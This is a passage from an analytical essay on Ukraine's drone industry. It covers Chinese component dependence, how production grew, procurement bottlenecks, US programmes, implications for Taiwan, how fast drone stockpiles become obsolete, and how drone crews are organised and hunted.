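| Motors | 14–25% | Magnets, copper wire, winding machines |
| Thermal cameras | 14–25% | Sensors and lenses |
| Battery packs | No percentage; many local assemblers | Cells from China, South Korea and Taiwan |

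A drone part can count as Ukrainian and still depend on China. Motor-G, a Ukrainian start-up, began mass production of drone motors in December 2024 and was approaching 100,000 a month in 2025. Each FPV drone needs four, so 100,000 motors would be enough for 25,000 drones, a tenth of the 250,000 that Ukraine's forces received in an average month of 2025. Motor-G still imports its magnets, largely from China.

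The magnets in drone motors contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and no substitute gives a small motor enough power for its weight. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* estimates that each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet and that China makes about 90% of the world's neodymium magnets. Seven million four-motor drones would need 140 to 420 tonnes of magnets. China made about 300,000 tonnes in 2024, so Ukraine's whole drone programme needs less than 0.2% of Chinese output.

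Such small quantities are hard for China to withhold, because a few lorryloads through a third country would make a real difference. Tollast (2025), in the RUSI paper *Drones*, concludes that Chinese restrictions may not threaten Ukraine's cheap drones in the near term, but that NATO countries will struggle to find substitutes when shortages come. One likely reason for the difference is that Ukrainian firms buy through intermediaries in Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, whereas the United States limits the use of Chinese components in its weapons.

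The shortage of thermal sensors is more serious. Andrii Taganskyi of the camera maker Odd Systems told Kullab that Ukraine needs about 4 million a year and that Europe makes about 600,000. Europe's entire output would meet only 15% of Ukraine's need.

Oleksandr Yakovenko, who runs the drone maker TAF, told Kullab that replacing all Chinese parts with Western ones could raise costs by up to 60% and cut production by a similar amount. A 60% price rise alone would reduce the number of drones Ukraine could buy with the same budget by only 37.5%. The rest of the estimated cut must reflect parts that Western factories cannot supply soon enough at any price.

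Russia depends on China even more. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Russian manufacturers assemble FPV drones mainly from Chinese parts and that Russia's imports of drone parts have tripled to $500 million. It argues that a Chinese ban on small motors would make the whole industry collapse. Frontelligence, in *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, counted at least 41 Chinese components in Russian-made Shaheds. Processors and memory are an exception. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, American firms made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory among the AI-related components, while China supplied under 9% of all the components studied.

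Russia has responded by buying factories. Yakovenko was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese plant, 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the plant. According to The Insider, Russian companies are also importing Chinese machines that wind motor coils, which could cut the sector's dependence on imports by at least a third.

Commercial parts make drones cheap and quick to build. But much of the manufacturing capacity behind both the Russian and Ukrainian armies is Chinese, and Beijing can favour one of them. President Zelensky told interviewers that China was "slightly on Russia's side" and that, for a country of its size, "'slightly' means a lot".

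### Fast growth from a small base

The Snake Island Institute estimates that Ukraine had 7 drone manufacturers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. Another of the institute's studies, by Semenchenko and Khomovska, reports growth from several dozen makers of uncrewed systems in 2022 to more than 900 companies. The 2022 figures differ so much that the two studies must define a manufacturer differently, but both show a huge rise. More than 160 of these companies can make FPV drones.

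Part of the rise in Ukraine's drone production replaced imports. Ukrainian factories made 2.2 million drones in 2024, more than 400 times as many as in 2022, but about four times the roughly 535,000 that Ukraine got from imports and domestic production together that year.

Drone assembly was easy to start in Ukraine. A workshop needs soldering irons, benches, test equipment and a parts supplier, and existing makers of plastic and aluminium goods could add drone frames to their products. ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* also points to the country's industrial past and its large civilian technology sector, which supplied people who could write software and design electronics.

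The Ukrainian state also made drones easier to produce and buy. In 2023 parliament waived VAT and customs duties on imported drones and components. By the end of that year the government's Brave1 programme had given out 135 grants worth $2.3 million, an average of about $17,000 each. Cities could return 10% to 100% of the income tax they collected from local military units, which then bought drones directly from the workshops. The government ended this arrangement around the start of 2024 and moved the tax revenue to the central budget.

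State purchasing soon made the business profitable. Euromaidan Press reports that the drone sector lost over 2 billion hryvnias in 2022, then earned profits of 4.6 billion in 2023 and more than 13.8 billion in 2024, on revenue of up to 100 billion ($2.3 billion). A profit of about 14% of revenue gives companies a strong reason to add assembly lines.

The tax waiver brought in as many drones as possible in 2023, but it later discouraged companies from making the parts. By the time of the institute's study in 2025, finished motors entered Ukraine free of VAT but the magnets for making them did not, so importing a Chinese motor could be cheaper than building one.

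Low wages make drones somewhat cheaper to build in Ukraine. One Ukrainian electronics maker told Steckler that it paid its average worker $500 a month, while comparable American workers earn over $5,000. If a drone took three hours of labour (an invented figure) and a month had 160 working hours, the labour would cost about $9 in Ukraine and $94 in the United States. The extra $85 would add about a fifth to the price of a $400 drone. An American manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", and blamed restrictions on Chinese components. Wages can explain only a small part of a gap that large.

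### Workshops that are hard to bomb

Small workshops also make the industry harder to destroy. If 160 companies each made the same number of drones, a missile that destroyed one of them would cut output by about 0.6%, and the workers could set up again in another basement or warehouse. Russia, by contrast, makes many of its Shaheds at a large factory in the Yelabuga special economic zone. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) tracks the site with satellite images and notes that China has reportedly supported it with components and machine tools.

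Ukrainian production is less dispersed than the number of companies suggests. If the plant that Petraeus described really made 3 million drones at one site, losing it would reduce Ukraine's output by far more than 0.6%. Motor production is concentrated too. Motor-G's factory is probably the largest of its kind in Europe, and losing it would affect all the assembly workshops that use its motors.

Russia has kept making drones in large numbers despite concentrating production. Ukraine's long-range drones can reach the factory at Yelabuga, yet Russia was making about 404 Shahed-type drones a day by January 2026. A big factory is a better target, but it is also easier to surround with air defences and can hold automated lines that would not fit in a basement. Dispersal also complicates software updates. Steckler notes that engineers need hours to fit new software to Ukraine's mixture of handmade,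 3D-printed and mass-produced drones.

Dispersing production protects final assembly much better than it protects the supply of motors, magnets and sensors. Russia can disrupt 160 workshops without finding them if it can outbid them for the output of one Chinese motor plant.

### Why lines stood idle

At the start of 2026, Ukraine's companies could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, but its forces had received only 3 million in 2025. Euromaidan Press cites an estimate that each brigade needed about 2,500 a month, several times what it was using.

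The companies lacked orders because the Ukrainian state and its allies were nearly their only customers. Kyiv had promised to allow exports, but a source in the Ministry of Defence told Euromaidan Press that nothing had changed in practice. Firms with idle assembly lines could not make up for the missing orders by exporting to countries such as Poland or Denmark.

Ukraine made 2.2 million drones in 2024, and drone companies took in up to $2.3 billion, so the average drone cost up to about $1,050. That is well above the price of an FPV drone because the total includes bombers and long-range models. At this rough price, the state would need about $21 billion a year to buy the 20 million drones that Ukraine says it could build annually.

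According to Korshak, Kyiv asked its allies for $60 billion in support for 2026, and 20 million drones would cost more than a third of that. The ministry estimated that its whole strategy for the year would cost $120 billion and wanted to spend about 80% of that on drones, air defence and artillery ammunition. Buying more drones therefore leaves less money for shells and Patriot missiles.

Even with the money, companies would need the parts. Building 20 million four-motor drones a year would take 80 million motors. At 100,000 a month, Motor-G would make 1.5% of them. The large capacity Ukraine claims is therefore a capacity to assemble drones from imported motors.

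More money reached the factories in 2026, when the procurement agency's drone contracts doubled in value and its deliveries more than tripled. Many production lines that stood idle in January were probably working by autumn. The published contract totals do not separate allied money from Ukraine's own, so they do not show how much of the improvement the allies paid for.

Some allied money came with conditions that conflicted with Ukraine's reliance on Chinese drone components. In August 2026 Kyiv reportedly secured an EU exemption that lets it buy them, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026). Hood, in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*, describes it as a waiver of EU procurement rules. European governments that want to reduce their own dependence on China had to let Ukraine become more dependent on it, because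 otherwise Ukraine would have had fewer drones.

Joint production abroad gives Ukraine advantages that funding alone does not, including factories that Russia cannot bomb without attacking a NATO country. Under Project Octopus, Ukrainian engineers design interceptor drones, British factories make them, and Ukraine tests and uses them. Germany has agreed to mass-produce Ukrainian designs on automated lines.

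Joint production has probably added little to Ukraine's drone supply so far. The defence ministry said in 2026 that 95% of the drones it procured, not counting donated ones, were Ukrainian-made. A commander in the Unmanned Systems Forces had told the outlet NV that he expected the 2026 surge to be mainly domestic. A factory in Britain is also farther from the crews whose complaints lead to design changes.

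### Can rich states copy it?

The United States has more money than Ukraine, but its first large attempt to field drones in large numbers went badly. The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 and aimed to field thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler, and most were $100,000 Switchblades.

Steckler interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator, and both blamed procedure more than technology. The Pentagon gave the programme no budget of its own, so it used the individual services' money and contracts. A committee of those services chose the drones. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition, although the whole weapon is a flying munition. Limited testing also left the Switchblade poorly prepared for the jamming in Ukraine.

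The Pentagon's next programme, Drone Dominance, makes companies compete for more than $1 billion in contracts. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with the British firm Skycutter, won the first contest with a fibre-optic drone, the Shrike 10. It scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up, on criteria that included ease of use and speed of production.

A Ukrainian victory in an American contest is good evidence that wartime experience matters and shows that Washington can buy some of that experience. The quantities remain small, as the Pentagon plans to order fewer than 200,000 drones by February 2027. Zakharchenko gives the programme's budget as $1.1 billion. If all of it went on those drones, each would cost at least $5,500, about 14 times the price of a $400 drone. The true price will be lower if the budget also covers later orders.

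The US Army's SkyFoundry programme, a partnership with private companies, has the larger goal of making and buying millions of drones within two to three years. This is only a target, and Replicator also began with one. Steckler expects that, even if SkyFoundry succeeds, most of its drones will be cheap models that people fly, with a much smaller number of larger autonomous ones.

The best American result so far is LUCAS, a long-range attack drone copied from the Shahed. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. So the Pentagon can move fast when it picks a simple design and a small firm and skips the usual procedure. But if a LUCAS cost as much as a $35,000 Shahed, $30 million would buy only about 860, or roughly two days of Russian production at the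 January 2026 rate. Steckler finds it unclear how far SpektreWorks could expand.

Parts are the main obstacle to expanding drone production. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers. In 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut off its battery supply, so Skydio had to ration batteries among its customers, including the US military. Defence24 reports that several Ukrainian companies now build drones with no Chinese components and that the Pentagon chose two of them for its Drone Dominance program. Some models can therefore be built without Chinese parts, but it would be much harder to build millions of drones a year that way.

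Civilian demand can also cause shortages of parts for uncrewed weapons. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, an American maker of uncrewed boats, told Steckler that his industry competes for engines with AI data centres, which buy the same Caterpillar models for their generators. Factories in rich countries are busy, so in peacetime weapons makers must outbid civilian customers.

A government at war can put its orders ahead of civilian ones, as the United States did in the Second World War. Steckler thinks a war with China would remove most of the bureaucratic and political obstacles but would not supply the missing parts, which nobody could replace quickly. Two theories he cites help explain why money has not been enough. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that how fast armies adopt a technology depends on its cost and on how much they must reorganise.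 Jeffrey Ding argues that an advantage goes to states that spread a technology widely, which may not be the states that invented it.

A rich state can copy a drone design within a year, but none has yet matched Ukraine's ability to make millions of drones. Ukraine developed that ability while fighting an enemy on its own territory, with access to Chinese parts and an army that would take almost any drone that worked.

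### Small states, China, or the old arms industry

Horowitz calls weapons that are both accurate and numerous "precise mass". For about fifty years, rich armed forces bought fewer and better weapons because accuracy was expensive. Cheap sensors, commercial satellites and software now let poorer states and armed groups hit distant targets in quantity, so they largely no longer have to choose between accuracy and numbers. If he is right, cheap mass should help the weaker side.

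The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked American warships more than 170 times and commercial ships 145 times between October 2023 and March 2025. They sank two merchant ships, and the United States spent about $1 billion defending shipping. *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (Hammes, 2025) even suggests that the Houthis defeated the United States, since the bombing stopped while they could still attack. Whether that is right depends on what each side wanted. By the same account, the Houthis had not hit any US Navy ships.

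Ukraine is the stronger example, but drones have brought it closer to parity than to superiority. Russia also makes them by the million. Rough equality in the war's most lethal weapon is still a remarkable achievement for a country with a much smaller economy than Russia's, and Ukraine would probably have done worse in a tank war. But Ukraine has tens of millions of people, an industrial past and wealthy allies, and a state without those would have a harder time.

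If military power comes to depend on ordinary manufacturing, however, China should benefit most, because it has the most manufacturing capacity. It already dominates the commercial drone market and the supply of motors, battery cells and magnets. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel at the National Defense University, cites a report that China has ordered a million one-way attack drones. Chinese models include the Sunflower, an improved version of the Shahed with a range of 2,000 kilometres.

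These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A small state can arm itself cheaply as long as the big manufacturer sells to it, as China has sold to both Ukraine and Russia at the same time. RUSI's Robert Tollast told Kullab that China "could direct more material to Russia while restricting supplies to the West". In a war with China itself, the small state would lose its supplier immediately. Cheap drones therefore favour small states in wars that China does not fight in, but they favour China in wars that it does.

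Sceptics reply that the traditional arms industry still matters most. According to Steckler, Ukraine fires thousands of air defence missiles and millions of artillery shells a year. Hammes, who wants the United States to move to cheap weapons, acknowledges that both armies were still using hundreds of thousands of shells, tens of thousands of anti-tank weapons and hundreds of vehicles. The clearest example is ballistic missiles, which Ukraine still needs Patriots to stop.

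The sceptics are right about missile defence and about the number of weapons an army still needs. Their case is weaker if they mean that drones are unimportant, because drones cause most of the casualties at the front. The thesis fits the fighting within a few dozen kilometres of the front, where an army can use FPV drones in place of some shells. It fits poorly for Kyiv, which depends on one specialised American production line for its defence against ballistic missiles.

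Hammes makes a broader case for industry, arguing that wars between healthy major powers since 1750 have ended through economic exhaustion. His list includes the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars, but not the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, which Prussia largely decided within months by defeating France's armies in the field. His claim therefore applies only to wars that last long enough for economic exhaustion to decide them.

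### What Ukraine can show about a war in the Pacific

Hammes applies these lessons to a war with China. He argues that American industry could not build enough of its current ships, aircraft and missiles by 2027 or even 2035, whatever the budget. He therefore wants cheap drones and missiles launched from ordinary shipping containers, which an enemy cannot tell from cargo until the weapons fire.

Some lessons from Ukraine apply elsewhere. A state can build a drone industry in two or three years if it buys in bulk and tolerates failures. Assembly capacity is of little use without parts, and factories need orders before they can reach full production. These lessons don't depend on geography, so a government in Taipei, Tokyo or Washington could act on them now.

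The weapons used in Ukraine would carry over less well to a war over Taiwan. Most FPV drones in Ukraine fly a few dozen kilometres at most, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. FPV drones would be useful against troops coming ashore, or when launched from boats close to the enemy, but not against a fleet in the open Pacific. Long-range attack drones can fly far enough, but someone must find a moving ship and track it for the hours a slow drone takes to arrive.

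Hammes argues that drones could still disable warships. He cites a study of attacks from 1967 to 1994, which found that an average of 1.2 cruise missile hits put a ship out of action, and accidental deck fires that put three American aircraft carriers out of service for between seven weeks and nine months each. But a Sunflower drone carries a 40-kilogram warhead, much smaller than the roughly 165-kilogram warheads of the Exocet missiles that hit British ships in the Falklands War. The carrier fires are the better evidence, because a small explosion among fuelled and armed aircraft can do far more damage than the warhead alone.

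Actual attacks at sea have had mixed results. Ukraine's explosive drone boats have sunk Russian warships in the Black Sea, which is small and nearly enclosed. The Houthis failed to hit an American warship in more than 170 attempts in the narrow waters off Yemen. Neither Ukraine nor the Houthis faced a navy as large as China's or had as many anti-ship missiles as China does.

Ukraine and Taiwan differ most in supply. Ukraine has land borders with friendly countries, and lorries bring parts across them every day. Taiwan is an island, and China would try to blockade it. China might also stop selling parts to countries that helped Taiwan. The war would interrupt Taiwan's exports of battery cells and electronics, on which Ukraine and its allies increasingly rely.

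Under a blockade, deliveries fall towards zero, so how long an army can fight depends on its initial stock. If Taiwan began with 100,000 drones, used 30% of what remained each month and received none (all invented figures), it would have fewer than 12,000 after six months. Factories on the island could keep working only until they ran out of imported motors and battery cells. The United States would have to ship drones from its own factories across an ocean and into range of Chinese missiles. China would be fighting next to its factories, and Hammes counts more than 9,000 large merchant ships that it could arm with containerised weapons.

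## How fast a stockpile of drones loses its value

A government that fears a blockade has reason to stockpile drones before a war starts, as armies have long done with artillery shells. But drones lose their value faster than shells, which still explode after decades in storage. If the enemy starts to jam the radio frequencies that an FPV drone uses, the drone becomes useless even if it has never been flown.

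Obsolescence is therefore a second kind of loss, on top of the drones that crews use up or the enemy destroys. New armour also makes drones obsolete, though usually only partly. *RUSI*, Unmanned Airspace's summary of a report by that institute, says that netting, bar armour, padding and small jammers are now ubiquitous on Russian vehicles. If a target that once took one hit to destroy now takes two, each stockpiled drone is worth half as much against it. Interceptor drones lose value when the enemy's drones get faster, as Russia's jet-powered ones have.

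### Adding obsolescence to the model

The stock-and-flow model needs one more term. Let D be the share of the stock that becomes obsolete each month, L the share that the army loses or uses up, and P the monthly deliveries. Then:

next month's useful stock = S × (1 − L − D) + P

With obsolescence included, the useful stock settles at S = P / (L + D) instead of P / L. The army that received 250 weapons and lost 10% of its stock each month settled at 2,500. If another 10.9% becomes obsolete each month, its useful stock settles at about 1,200, and it would need more than twice as many deliveries to get back to 2,500.

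If a stockpile loses 10.9% of its remaining usefulness each month, its usefulness halves every six months. Of a million stored drones, 500,000 would still be useful after six months and 250,000 after a year, although all million would still be in storage. These figures depend heavily on the six-month half-life, which is an assumption.

| Half-life | Obsolete each month (D) | Still useful after a year, from 1 million stored | Useful force with 250 deliveries a month and 10% losses |
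|---|---|---|---|
| No obsolescence | 0% | 1,000,000 | 2,500 |
| 12 months | 5.6% | 500,000 | 1,600 |
| 6 months | 10.9% | 250,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 months | 20.6% | 62,500 | 820 |
| 1.5 months | 37.0% | 3,900 | 530 |

The faster an army uses its drones, the smaller the share that becomes obsolete before use. That share is D / (L + D), where L is the fraction of the stock used each month and D is the fraction that becomes obsolete. With a six-month half-life, it is just over half for an army that uses 10% of its stock a month and 18% for one that uses 50%. In peacetime L is close to zero, so almost every drone becomes obsolete in storage. To keep a million useful drones, a government would then have to buy about 109,000 a month, which would cost about $520 million a year at $400 each.

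Russia fires its Shaheds soon after making them, so they have little time to age. Beskrestnov read the production dates on weapons that Ukraine had shot down or recovered, and UNITED24 Media's *Days-old Shahed drone strike on Kharkiv* (2026) reports that the Shaheds were typically 5 to 15 days old. Iskander ballistic missiles were dated 2025, which suggests that Russia keeps a standing reserve of them. Beskrestnov concludes that Russia cannot make enough drones to build large reserves, so the Shaheds' recent dates probably reflect demand at the front more than a policy of avoiding obsolescence.

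### Evidence of real half-lives

The best evidence comes from *Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024), a RUSI study that draws on interviews with Ukrainian operators and technicians. In mid-2023, a new control or navigation system worked best for about two weeks, then got worse over the next four. Six to 12 weeks after its first use, Russian forces knew enough about its signals to start jamming it effectively along the whole front. Near the Shipovnik-Aero, a specialised Russian jamming system, they needed only about two weeks.

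Other estimates are longer. According to TechRadar's *The second life of drones*, a frequency stayed usable for six months in 2023 and for three months or less by 2026. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) says, without giving a source, that new battlefield technology stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025. Nikolaus Lang of the consultancy BCG told Euronews (2026) that drones evolve every three to six months.

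These estimates measure how long a control system resists jamming, how long a frequency stays open, or how soon a newer model arrives. None of them measures how many drones in a warehouse still work. Replacement cycles probably exaggerate obsolescence, because a new model can replace an old one that still flies. Jamming also varies from place to place. TechRadar reports that Ukrainian crews used military chat rooms to pass drones with jammed frequencies to units in sectors where those frequencies still worked. A half-life of three to six months is therefore only a reasonable guess for a mixed stock of radio-controlled FPV drones that nobody updates.

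A stock of identical drones would lose its value suddenly, because one countermeasure would defeat all of them at about the same time. Colonel Dustin Thomas, who runs an American command that oversees contracts for uncrewed systems, gives a hypothetical example in Breaking Defense's *In the rush to buy drones, make sure not to stockpile obsolescence* (2026). The Pentagon buys 100,000 drones at $1,000 each and uses 30,000 before the enemy finds a countermeasure. Each drone used has cost about $3,300, not counting storage and transport.

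A drone's age may also matter less than what the enemy has learned about it. Russian forces adapted their jamming to new systems by collecting signals from them, which they could do only once Ukraine was using them. A radio that the enemy has never encountered could keep its value in storage for a year and lose it within weeks of its first use. This favors keeping a secret reserve, but nobody could test it against the enemy's real jammers. Secrecy also doesn't help drones with common commercial radios, which the enemy already knows.

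Ukraine's forces received over a million more FPV drones in 2025 than they flew, and obsolescence may explain part of the gap. TechRadar says the state orders drones in batches of 10,000 to 20,000 and that conditions at the front can change before they arrive. Some units had hundreds of unusable drones to give away, but TechRadar reports only thousands of such drones in total.

### From radio to fibre and back

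In 2023 FPV drones worked mainly on two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, according to Molloy. In early 2024 a vehicle with a single jamming module covering those bands was fairly safe, and drivers described drones dropping in front of their pickups. Euromaidan Press reports that by spring Russian drones were using frequencies from 750 to 1,050 megahertz. A vehicle needed four or five modules by summer and seven by autumn. A jammer that was effective in January had therefore lost most of its value by the end of the year, even if it was still in working order.

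By 2025 the drones used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy found too few jammers along the front to cover them all. Many pilots had also switched from analogue to digital video, whose links can hop between frequencies and are much harder to intercept. Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch an analogue feed and see which target the drone was approaching.

Jammers don't work on the fibre-optic drones that appeared in March 2024, so the countermeasures have been physical. Soldiers fired shotguns at the drones and followed the cables back to the crews, and Ukraine's long-range drones struck Russian factories that make optical fibre, according to Euromaidan Press. Closing the doors of barns and garages also helps keep the drones out. Winter weather sometimes stops them too. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s jam-proof drones have one weakness* (2026) reports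 that frost froze the cable on its spools and grounded the drones at a Kyiv training centre.

None of these countermeasures has worked as well against fibre-optic drones as jamming once did against radio drones. Molloy reports that more than two years after the first sighting, Russia was extending the range of its fibre-optic drones to as much as 65 kilometres. Fibre has therefore kept its value for years, compared with months for particular radio frequencies.

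Radio drones did not disappear, however. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (August 2025) predicted that Russia would keep flying many of them, so jammers were still essential. A countermeasure keeps some value as long as the enemy still uses what it counters.

### Two weeks or two years

A design also loses value while officials test it. According to Steckler, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system before 2022, and now takes as little as two weeks. If a design's value halves every six months from the start of testing, it keeps about 95% of that value after two weeks, 25% after one year and 6% after two years.

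The fastest approval took two weeks, but some have taken far longer. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the non-profit Dignitas Ukraine, told The Strategist that her group had invented a mobile drone repair workshop in early 2023. Certification took nine months, even though the group had written the criteria itself. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs* that it has waived its flight rules for single-use and small drones, and dropped a rule that operators mark drones with their contact details. These waivers end three months after martial law does.

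American weapons usually take much longer to develop and deploy. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) puts the typical Western programme at five to ten years from concept to deployment. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to give it up.

Haste can also cause delays. The THAAD missile defence system began testing in 1995, three years after the contract, and its tests failed for years. Lockheed, its maker, blamed rushed development and poor quality control, and the army did not receive the first system until 2008. Small drones can be developed faster, even in the United States. Between January and September 2025, the Pentagon's innovation unit chose contractors and completed a prototype for its Artemis drone programme, according to Defense One (2025).

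In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Steckler reports that two former directors warned of "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The cuts may not speed up approval, because American law still requires tests under realistic combat conditions, and an office with about a quarter of its former staff must either check less or take longer.

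Quick approval gets a drone to the front while it is still effective, but leaves much of the testing to the crews. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This is sensible for a $400 drone if the fault is common and the crew has other models. Discovering the Switchblade's weakness against jamming in this way was much more expensive, at $100,000 per drone.

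Short trials often miss rare faults. Twenty test flights have an 82% chance of missing a fault that affects one flight in a hundred. If that fault only makes the drone crash in a field, the army can tolerate losing 1% of its drones. But suppose a fault set off the charge beside the crew once in 10,000 launches. A two-week trial would almost certainly miss it, and an army that made three million launches a year would have about 300 such accidents. Giving up a drone after it has killed civilians by mistake also doesn't undo the deaths.

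Two weeks is also too short to show how a drone survives a winter in storage, or whether its radio will interfere with those of neighbouring units. Ruzic argues that Ukrainians accept such risks because their country's survival is at stake, and that armies at peace could copy some practices, such as placing engineers with combat units, but not the whole system.

### A stockpile or a working factory

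NATO governments now have to decide whether to stockpile finished drones. *Unprepared for Drone War?* (McNabb, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that found Finland and others learning how quickly drone software, communications and navigation go out of date. Defense One reports that American commanders in Europe were nevertheless stockpiling drones for NATO's eastern flank in 2025. Thomas would store components instead of finished drones and maintain flexible factories.

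An army still needs finished drones for the first months of a war. Suppose it needs 100,000 a month from the first day, and its factories start at 20,000 a month and raise output by 20,000 each month, reaching 100,000 in the fifth. Over the first four months, the army must take 80,000 + 60,000 + 40,000 + 20,000 = 200,000 drones from storage. If the factories have closed and take six months to reopen, the shortfall is 800,000.

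The working factories can also supply the stockpile. At 20,000 drones a month and a six-month half-life, a peacetime stock settles at about 183,000 useful drones, close to the 200,000 the army needs. At $400 each, the drones would cost $96 million a year. The figures are invented, but they show that one budget can pay for both the stockpile and the production line, as long as the army keeps buying.

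This would leave the army with a growing pile of obsolete drones. Benitez offers three ways to keep factories busy in peacetime. Using weapons up in training suits FPV drones best, because pilots can train with the oldest ones on a range without jammers, even drones that would be useless at the front. In an emergency, the army can send the drones meant for training to the front.

Replacing equipment on a schedule costs less if the army can renew some parts without replacing the whole weapon. Benitez notes that carmakers refresh their models every five to seven years, whereas drone designs in Ukraine change within weeks. Any schedule is vulnerable because the enemy decides when a radio stops working. Sharing parts with civilian products keeps costs down but increases dependence on Chinese suppliers. Benitez also suggests that attack drones could serve as targets for air defence crews.

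Donating drones, like training with them, can get them used before they age and let crews report what fails. British deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 drones in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, according to Ruzic. Crews learn less from small shipments. Tollast told the Financial Times in *Europe struggles to stockpile fast-changing drones* (2026) that sending a few hundred drones at a time, without rapid modification, would not bring great results.

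### The parts that keep their value

Most of an obsolete drone is still usable. Bronk and Watling call the airframe "the constant but least important component" and say that software, sensors and radios need updates every 6 to 12 weeks. They recommend that armies buy subsystems instead of complete packages and get the legal right to alter them. A sealed product that only its maker can change quickly becomes obsolete.

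ReDrone, a Ukrainian workshop set up by the Sternenko Community Foundation, replaces outdated video transmitters on up to 2,000 drones a month and repairs others with motors and controllers taken from defective ones. According to TechRadar, workshops rebuild drones faster than factories deliver replacements. This can be true only for particular units, because 2,000 drones a month is less than 1% of Ukraine's average monthly FPV deliveries in 2025.

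Refitting drones on a larger scale would take little labour but could require many new parts. Zaichyky's *About the drone workshop that helps to destroy the russians* says that repairing a drone, most often by changing its control or video channel, usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. At 45 minutes each, refitting the 750,000 obsolete drones in the earlier example would occupy about 290 people for a year. The drones would also need up to 750,000 new transmitters, and Zaichyky lists high-power transmitters and batteries as its greatest needs. If workshops could refit half the drones that became obsolete, the army with 250 deliveries a month would settle at about 1,600 useful drones instead of 1,200.

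The parts most worth storing age slowly and are hard to buy in a war. The table applies those two tests.

| Part | How it loses value | Case for storing it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive charges | Very slowly, unless armour improves | Strong |
| Motors and magnets | Slowly | Strong, because most magnets come from China |
| Thermal cameras | Slowly, as sensors improve | Strong, because they are scarce |
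| Battery cells | Gradually, through chemical ageing | Good, if the army uses the oldest first |
| Airframes | Slowly | Weak, because workshops can make them quickly |
| Radios and video transmitters | Within months, through jamming | Weak, unless crews can change their frequencies |

Thomas puts much of his hope in 3D printers and other machines that can switch quickly between designs, and cites drone manufacturing at the 2026 RIMPAC naval exercise. Printers mainly make airframes, which become outdated slowly, so they help more with replacing losses than with obsolescence. Printers would matter more if a new threat required a differently shaped drone.

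Workers also have to assemble the stored parts into weapons. If assembly takes three hours per drone, as in the earlier wage example, building 100,000 drones a month would require about 1,900 full-time workers. An army that stores parts therefore has to keep enough experienced workers on the line in peacetime to train the rest.

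## Drone crews as the limit on mass

Trained people are even harder to stockpile than parts, and a drone that nobody can fly adds nothing to an army's strength. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) said that a drone is easy to replace but a pilot is not. A unit can receive a new FPV drone within days, but turning a recruit into a pilot who can fly most missions alone takes about half a year.

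### Who is in a crew

An FPV crew usually has three people. The pilot flies the drone using a headset. A second person follows the map and the reconnaissance video, guides the pilot to the target and talks to other units. A third fits the battery, attaches the explosive charge and sets the drone out for launch. The jobs overlap because crews have to make their own repairs. A member of Ukraine's Typhoon drone unit, quoted in Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* (2025), said FPV pilots also need engineering knowledge to get a crashed drone flying again.

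Most people who take part in drone operations do not fly the drones. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, which have about 15,000 people, advertise roughly one pilot's job for every two that involve no flying. About 80,000 people across the Ukrainian armed forces take part in drone operations. The number of pilots is secret, but pilots and commanders interviewed in May 2026 put it at 25,000 to 40,000. The lower figure fits the total better, since with two other people for each pilot, 25,000 pilots would mean a force of 75,000 and 40,000 pilots would mean 120,000.

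### How armies hunt crews

Russia's defence ministry created Rubicon, its best-known unit for hunting drone crews, in August 2024. Rubicon has about 5,000 fighters, according to the Ukrainian outlet prm.ua. It uses radio reconnaissance and surveillance drones to find operators up to 10 kilometres from the front and attacks them with strike drones.

Rubicon also attacks what the crews depend on. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* describes strikes on supply vehicles, antennas and Starlink satellite internet terminals. A terminal probably costs less than the drone that hits it, but losing it cuts the crew off from the rest of the unit. The deputy commander of one Ukrainian drone unit said the Russians struck "our logistics and our eyes" first.

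According to StrategyPage's *Drone Operators and Losses*, a drone team keeps dozens of drones in its bunker and can use dozens on a busy day, so someone has to keep bringing more. Supply runs are the most dangerous job because anyone in the open is a target, and teams suffer most of their losses when they move to a new bunker. Ukrainian crews protect themselves by hiding their positions, changing launch sites and moving as little as possible. These precautions save lives but probably also reduce the number of flights.

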